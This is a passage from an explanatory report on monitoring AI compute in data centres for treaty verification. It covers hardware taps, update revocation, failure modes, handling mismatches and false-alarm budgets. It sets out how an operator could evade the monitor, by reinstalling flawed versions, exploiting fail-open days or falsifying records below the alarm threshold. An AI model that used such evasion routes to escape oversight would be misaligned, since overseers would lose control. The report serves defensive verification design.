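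The best protection is to have little to patch. Cankaya's taps have no software, while the computers in the sealed room can load new programs whenever the rules or the known attacks change. If a program in the room is faulty, the taps' records stay valid, so the verifier can check old traffic again with the corrected version. A cheater therefore has to avoid detection by later software as well as the current version. A flaw in the taps would be much worse, because the parties would have to replace all 40 and could no longer rely on the records.

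For the example monitor, it makes most sense to combine taps that never change, a certified update process for the room's computers, and ordinary evaluations for planned changes. The parties should also install each update on one of the three computers first and compare its verdicts with the others'. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, largely because it went to everyone at once.

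Installing a new version isn't enough if the operator can reinstall the old one and exploit its flaw. The parties can prevent this by revoking the old version.

1. Both sign a notice with the hash of the new version, the number of the oldest version still allowed and a cut-off date.
2. When a device installs the update, it raises a counter that can't go down, and from then on refuses to start any version with a lower number.
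3. The device makes a new signing key and erases the old one. The parties certify the new key for the new version only.
4. From the cut-off date, the verifier treats anything signed with the old key as no result.
5. The verifier re-runs extra samples from the period when somebody could have exploited the flaw.

If the flaw could produce a false "yes", the cut-off should be the day the parties learn of it. If it could only crash the monitor, they can allow a few weeks.

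### When the monitor breaks

A designer has to choose whether the accelerators stop when the monitor fails, which engineers call failing closed, or keep running, which is called failing open. Rental prices vary with the chip and the contract, but at an assumed $2 an hour per accelerator, the example data centre earns $480,000 a day.

| | Accelerators stop | Accelerators keep running |
|---|---|---|
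| Cost of one day | $480,000 in lost rent | Up to about 9 × 10^23 unmonitored operations, at 10^15 a second per accelerator |
| Cost of the ten days allowed each year | $4.8 million | Up to about 9 × 10^24 operations |
| Who gains from causing a fault | A rival or saboteur who wants the data centre idle | A prover who wants a day without checks |

If the accelerators stopped, ten bad days would cost more than the monitor's $3 million budget. If they kept running, a prover that used all ten days for one secret training run would still be far short of 10^26 operations, but it could run an unapproved model from the first minute. With the example monitor, the accelerators must keep running, because its requirements forbid it from ever stopping a job.

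Most failures need not leave a gap in the evidence. If the computers in the sealed room break down, the taps keep recording and the verifier can check the stored traffic later, so the "yes" arrives late. A gap opens only when a tap fails or the hashes are lost. The prover can then move work away from the affected group of 256 accelerators until someone replaces the tap. Moving the work costs about $12,300 a day. Spare taps are cheap by comparison, since parts for the whole data centre cost about as much as two hours' rent.

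A treaty that paused training might need the opposite rule. David (in Somerville) (2026) argues in *Recent work on AI workload verification*, a survey by a self-described non-expert, that the tools are not ready, so a pause agreed today would probably mean shutting data centres down. Data centres would then need working monitors to restart, and one whose monitor failed for long would have to close again.

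### Faults and cheating

When a re-run answer doesn't match the recorded one, the cause may be cheating, a wrong entry in the log or a hardware error. Google expected silent hardware errors, which change a result without any warning, to affect the training of its first Gemini models every week or two. Cankaya warns that an agreement will collapse if the verifier treats every fault as a violation. He wants tests to establish the typical false alarms before deployment, and a procedure that always ends by attributing a mismatch to error or malice, but he doesn't specify the procedure.

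The parties could agree on steps that reveal a little more each time:

1. The three computers in the sealed room repeat the check. If the answers now match, the case closes and nobody outside learns more than that it happened.
2. The computers feed the recorded answer back through the approved model token by token. A brief hardware error will usually have changed one token, after which the model agrees with the record again. An unapproved model would disagree in many places.
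3. The prover tells the verifier which accelerator did the work and hands over its error log.
4. Engineers from both sides test that accelerator together.
5. A neutral panel sees the customer's request and the answer, and decides.

Each step needs a deadline, and a party that refuses to cooperate should lose the case. Missing traffic should count as a failed check from the start. The prover can protect itself against disk failures by keeping a second copy.

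Some cases will remain unexplained, so the parties also need to agree on how many they will accept. War on the Rocks' *Proving the Negative* recounts a precedent from the 1963 talks on a nuclear test ban. Seismologists could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, so the two sides bargained over the number of on-site inspections. Moscow offered three a year and Washington wanted seven. Both figures were political judgements about how much uncertainty a government could accept. The treaty signed later that year did not cover underground tests.

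### How many false alarms to expect in a month

Suppose the verifier makes 3,000 checks a day, or 90,000 a month, and one honest record in 10,000 fails to reproduce. That rate is an assumption, because there seems to be no published figure for re-run answers. The verifier should expect an average of nine false alarms a month. The number will vary by chance, so if the verifier set a limit of nine and accused the prover whenever failures exceeded it, it would accuse an honest prover in about 41% of months. Raising the limit to 18 would reduce this to about one month in 400.

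The last column below gives the share of false records that would break the budget within a month with 95% probability.

| Honest records that fail | False alarms expected in a month | Suitable monthly budget | False records caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.9 | 4 | 0.009% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 9 | 18 | 0.02% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 90 | 118 | 0.05% |

Even at the worst of these rates, the monitor could find violations smaller than 0.1% within a month. But someone would have to investigate 90 cases, and a patient cheater could stay within the budget. In the middle row, a cheater who falsified 0.01% of records would go unnoticed in more than half of all months. At 850 million requests a day, that is 85,000 answers a day from an unapproved model.

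The daily report needs its own limit on mismatches. If a single mismatch made the day's answer "no result", a failure rate of one in 10,000 would spoil about eight days a month, and even one in 100,000 would use up the year's allowance of ten spoiled days. If the report allowed up to three mismatches a day, a rate of one in 10,000 would spoil about one day in ten years.

The current probe is much further from practical use on this measure. At one false alarm per 8.8 accelerator-hours, 10,000 accelerators would produce about 820,000 false alarms a month. That rate is unreliable because it is based on one event, but even the low end of the statistical range gives about 20,000 a month. Until longer tests find a much lower rate, the verifier could use such alarms only to decide which records to sample first.
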